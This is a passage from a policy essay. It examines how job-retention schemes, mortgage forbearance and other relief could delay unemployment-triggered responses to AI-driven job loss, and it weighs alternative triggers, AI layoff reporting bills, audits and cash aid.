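Workers on the scheme lose little from this delay, because they still receive wages. If the scheme ended in October and they all lost their jobs, unemployment would jump to 9.0 percent in November and the three-month average would pass 8.5 percent in January. The longer benefits would be in place before their first 26 weeks of benefits ran out.

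People laid off by employers outside the scheme would lose far more. Someone laid off at the start of January 2028 would use up regular benefits by July. With the scheme in place, they would then get 13 extra weeks, and perhaps 13 more after the September figure came out, compared with 52 or more without the scheme.

Wyden's draft ties longer benefits to the unemployment rate, and it also has a section on short-time compensation, the American form of short-time work. Wider use of that program would hold down the rate that triggers the longer benefits. Congress could fix this by basing the trigger on an adjusted rate that counts workers on such schemes as unemployed, like the rate calculated earlier for Britain.

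### Gradual job losses could miss most triggers

The unemployment rate can also understate the damage even without any relief. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares four scenarios for the next 30 years, offered as illustrations, not forecasts, with all changes measured against current official projections.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Unemployment (points) | Labor force participation (points) | Who gets the extra income |
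|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Everyone, in proportion |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | The top fifth |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | The top fifth |
| Major permanent job loss | 1.0 | +2 | −4 | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

If unemployment would otherwise be 4.0 percent, major permanent job loss raises it only to 6.0 percent. The country has 6 percent fewer workers, but most of the missing ones have stopped looking for jobs and so don't count as unemployed. Under Wyden's 2025 bill, the unemployed would qualify for only 13 extra weeks of benefits. In the scenario where new jobs emerge, unemployment reaches 5.0 percent, below the 5.5 percent trigger. A rise spread over many years would probably never meet the half-point condition either.

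Mortgage defaults could reveal job losses that the unemployment rate leaves out. A former accountant who has given up looking for work isn't counted as unemployed but may still miss a mortgage payment. A long payment pause would keep that person out of the default figures too. Forbearance is therefore most likely to delay policy if jobs disappear slowly and people leave the labor force or find new work at much lower pay.

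A better trigger would reduce the problem. Under the Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*, a fall in unemployment would cut benefits only if the share of prime-age adults with a job had also risen. Benefits would continue if unemployment fell only because people had stopped looking for work. Congress could also start benefits when that share dropped, but benefits might then start because more parents were staying home with children.

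The choice of fiscal response depends on which scenario occurs, and Dynan and colleagues do not think anyone can reliably assign probabilities to the scenarios. They therefore see particular value in policies that would work in several of them. Automatic unemployment benefits meet this test fairly well, because they cost little extra if few people lose their jobs. But they do not help workers who keep their jobs while the gains go to the top fifth, and in that scenario unemployment and mortgage defaults would not necessarily rise.

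### Asking employers about AI

Several bills would measure AI layoffs directly. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make major companies and federal agencies report them to the Department of Labor, which would compile a public report. Under a second bill, described in PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* summary, employers that must give notice of a mass layoff would have to say when AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it.

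GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose a marketing agency buys AI tools, loses its largest client and lays off 100 people. The agency could defensibly attribute almost any number of those layoffs to AI, from zero to 100. It would report a low number if it feared bad publicity, and a high one if workers displaced by AI received extra help.

These reports would also miss people whom employers never hired, and AI's effect seems clearest so far in hiring. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, describes a bill by Senators Banks and Hickenlooper that would add questions about AI to federal surveys. Experts told a Senate subcommittee that AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. A survey could detect such changes, though it would take time to build a useful record.

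A mortgage pause wouldn't affect any of these reports, because the employer files its notice before the worker misses a payment. A job-retention scheme would, and so would limits on dismissal like those Chinese courts have imposed, because an employer that keeps its staff has no layoff to report.

Wyden's draft includes a narrower benefit called Transition Wages, for people who retrain after technology displaces them. Deciding who qualifies would raise the same problem as the layoff reports. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility among the difficulties of a separate AI program and recommends strengthening benefits for everyone who loses a job.

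### Company commitments and policies without a trigger

Hall wants AI companies to commit in advance to share profits and compensate displaced workers if unemployment reaches an agreed level. Nobody would have to agree today on how bad things will get. But the companies would gain from anything that kept unemployment below that level. In the example above, a commitment triggered by a rise of two percentage points would take effect in April without the job-retention scheme and in October with it, so the companies might lobby for the scheme.

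Hall doubts that the public would accept a settlement designed by AI companies. The Free Systems essay lists a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a public wealth fund and a robot tax among OpenAI's proposals. Anthropic's include taxes on computing power and an adjustment program modeled on aid to workers who lose jobs to trade. The taxes and wealth funds don't depend on labor statistics, but adjustment aid would have to identify which workers had lost jobs to AI.

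Some bills in Congress don't depend on labor data either. Wyden's separate tax package would impose an excise tax on data centers and spend the money on worker assistance. Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing new data centers until safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment were in place. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) would create a board to support training as employers adopt AI. Each measure could start before anyone had lost a job to AI, though a majority would still have to vote for it.

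| Policy | What starts it | Relief that could delay it | Relief with little direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's longer benefits | Unemployment rate | Job-retention schemes, support for failing employers | Mortgage and student loan pauses |
| Transition Wages | Finding that technology displaced the worker | Job-retention schemes | Mortgage and student loan pauses |
| Reports of AI layoffs | Layoffs and employers' stated reasons | Job-retention schemes, limits on dismissal | Mortgage and student loan pauses |
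| Company profit-sharing | Unemployment rate | Job-retention schemes, support for failing employers | Mortgage and student loan pauses |
| Data center tax, training board | A vote in Congress | Any relief that lowers public pressure | None for certain |
| New help for displaced homeowners | Pressure from borrowers and lenders | Mortgage pause | Student loan pause |

"Support for failing employers" covers suspended insolvency filings and the kind of lending that kept Japanese zombie firms open. Both preserve jobs for a time and so lower the unemployment rate, but probably by much less than a national furlough scheme would.

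### When delay might help

Relief can give Congress time to write a better law. Hall worries that politicians in a populist wave would adopt whatever ideas were already available, such as blunt bans on using AI in certain industries. If a six-month mortgage pause prevented panic, legislators could compare alternatives before acting. The pause would also permanently prevent some defaults rather than just hide them.

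The extra time that forbearance gives policymakers helps only if they use it, and American thrift regulators and India's central bank mostly did not. Hall proposes drafting and debating policies before the crisis, so that legislators would need less time once it began.

Generous relief can also draw attention to a problem, as the published count of British furlough claims did. A program that costs billions gives the opposition a reason to ask how long it will last. Relief is more likely to delay policy when it requires neither public money nor an application, as with accounting exemptions and loan amendments by private lenders. Officials and lenders can renew these without much public debate.

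Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, raised a different objection in 2026, that the unemployment rate may be misleading in a productivity boom. Rising unemployment usually means that people and companies are spending too little, so lower interest rates or tax cuts can help. If AI is replacing workers while spending and output grow, the same increase may call for retraining and income support instead. A policy triggered at 8.5 percent unemployment would start in either case. This matters little for unemployment benefits, because workers need an income whatever the cause. An automatic general tax cut would be much riskier, because it could raise prices without bringing back the jobs.

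### Relief that preserves information

A government could offer relief and still learn who is in trouble. It could require mortgage servicers to report each borrower's last occupation and reason for pausing, then publish monthly totals by region. Borrowers often won't know whether they lost their job because of AI, so occupation would probably be more useful than the stated reason. A rise in paused loans among accountants but not nurses would be worth investigating. Questioning 400,000 borrowers for ten minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, a modest amount of work for a program that might defer $21.6 billion in payments. Servicers should grant the pause first and ask afterward, so that paperwork does not keep out people who need help. The government would also have to withhold counts for small places, where neighbors could identify a borrower.

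An end date forces officials to decide whether relief is still justified, especially if only a vote in Congress can extend it. But relief may then end while jobs are still scarce. In 1992 Congress provided 20 or 26 weeks of extra unemployment benefits but ordered a cut if the national unemployment rate averaged less than 7 percent over two months. The rate fell to 6.9 percent in May 1993 and returned to 7 percent in June, which triggered the cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dip in Jobless Rate Leads to Cuts in Extended Benefits*. Reducing relief in stages would soften such a cutoff but make the program longer.

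Before extending a pause, the servicer could check the borrower's new income. A borrower whose new job pays much less probably needs a modified loan or a sale, not more arrears. A borrower still looking for work could get the extension. This would separate many temporary losses from lasting ones while they were still small. But it could discourage people from accepting lower-paid jobs if that ended their pause, so the check should lead to a modified loan rather than a demand for full payment. It would also take servicers time and exclude some borrowers who could not produce documents.

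Independent audits are useful where lenders decide for themselves which loans are sound. Mortgages are smaller and more numerous than the corporate loans India's examiners checked, so auditors would need a random sample. Checking 5,000 of 400,000 paused mortgages would estimate the share of borrowers unlikely to resume payments to within about 1.4 percentage points, assuming the auditors judged each case correctly. Acting on the results could cost more than the audit itself. If they reveal losses that lenders cannot absorb, the government may have to provide capital or accept that weakened lenders will lend less.

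The most expensive alternative is to give people cash instead of deferring their debts. Wyden's draft would require states to pay at least 75 percent of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If that average is $1,500, a laid-off professional might get $1,000 a week, or about $4,300 a month. That would almost cover the $4,500 mortgage in the earlier example but leave nothing for food.

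Cash aid is also hard to limit to people with mortgages. If 400,000 paused mortgages reflect 2 million layoffs, paying all 2 million people $1,000 a week for a year would cost $104 billion. The cost would be lower if some found work sooner, but taxpayers would not get the money back, while lenders might eventually recover the paused payments. The National Employment Law Project puts the benefit to the economy at $1.90 for each dollar paid in a downturn, though the benefit would probably be smaller if spending were already strong.

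Faster growth might help cover the cost. In the shared-gains scenario, Dynan and colleagues estimate that federal debt after 30 years would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than projected. But 30 of those points depend on government spending growing more slowly than the economy, which voters may not accept. Even with the full reduction, debt would be higher than it is now.

Cash aid is better than deferral for a worker whose old salary will not return, because it adds nothing to the debt. It also makes missed payments informative again, since a borrower who falls behind despite the aid probably can no longer afford their mortgage.
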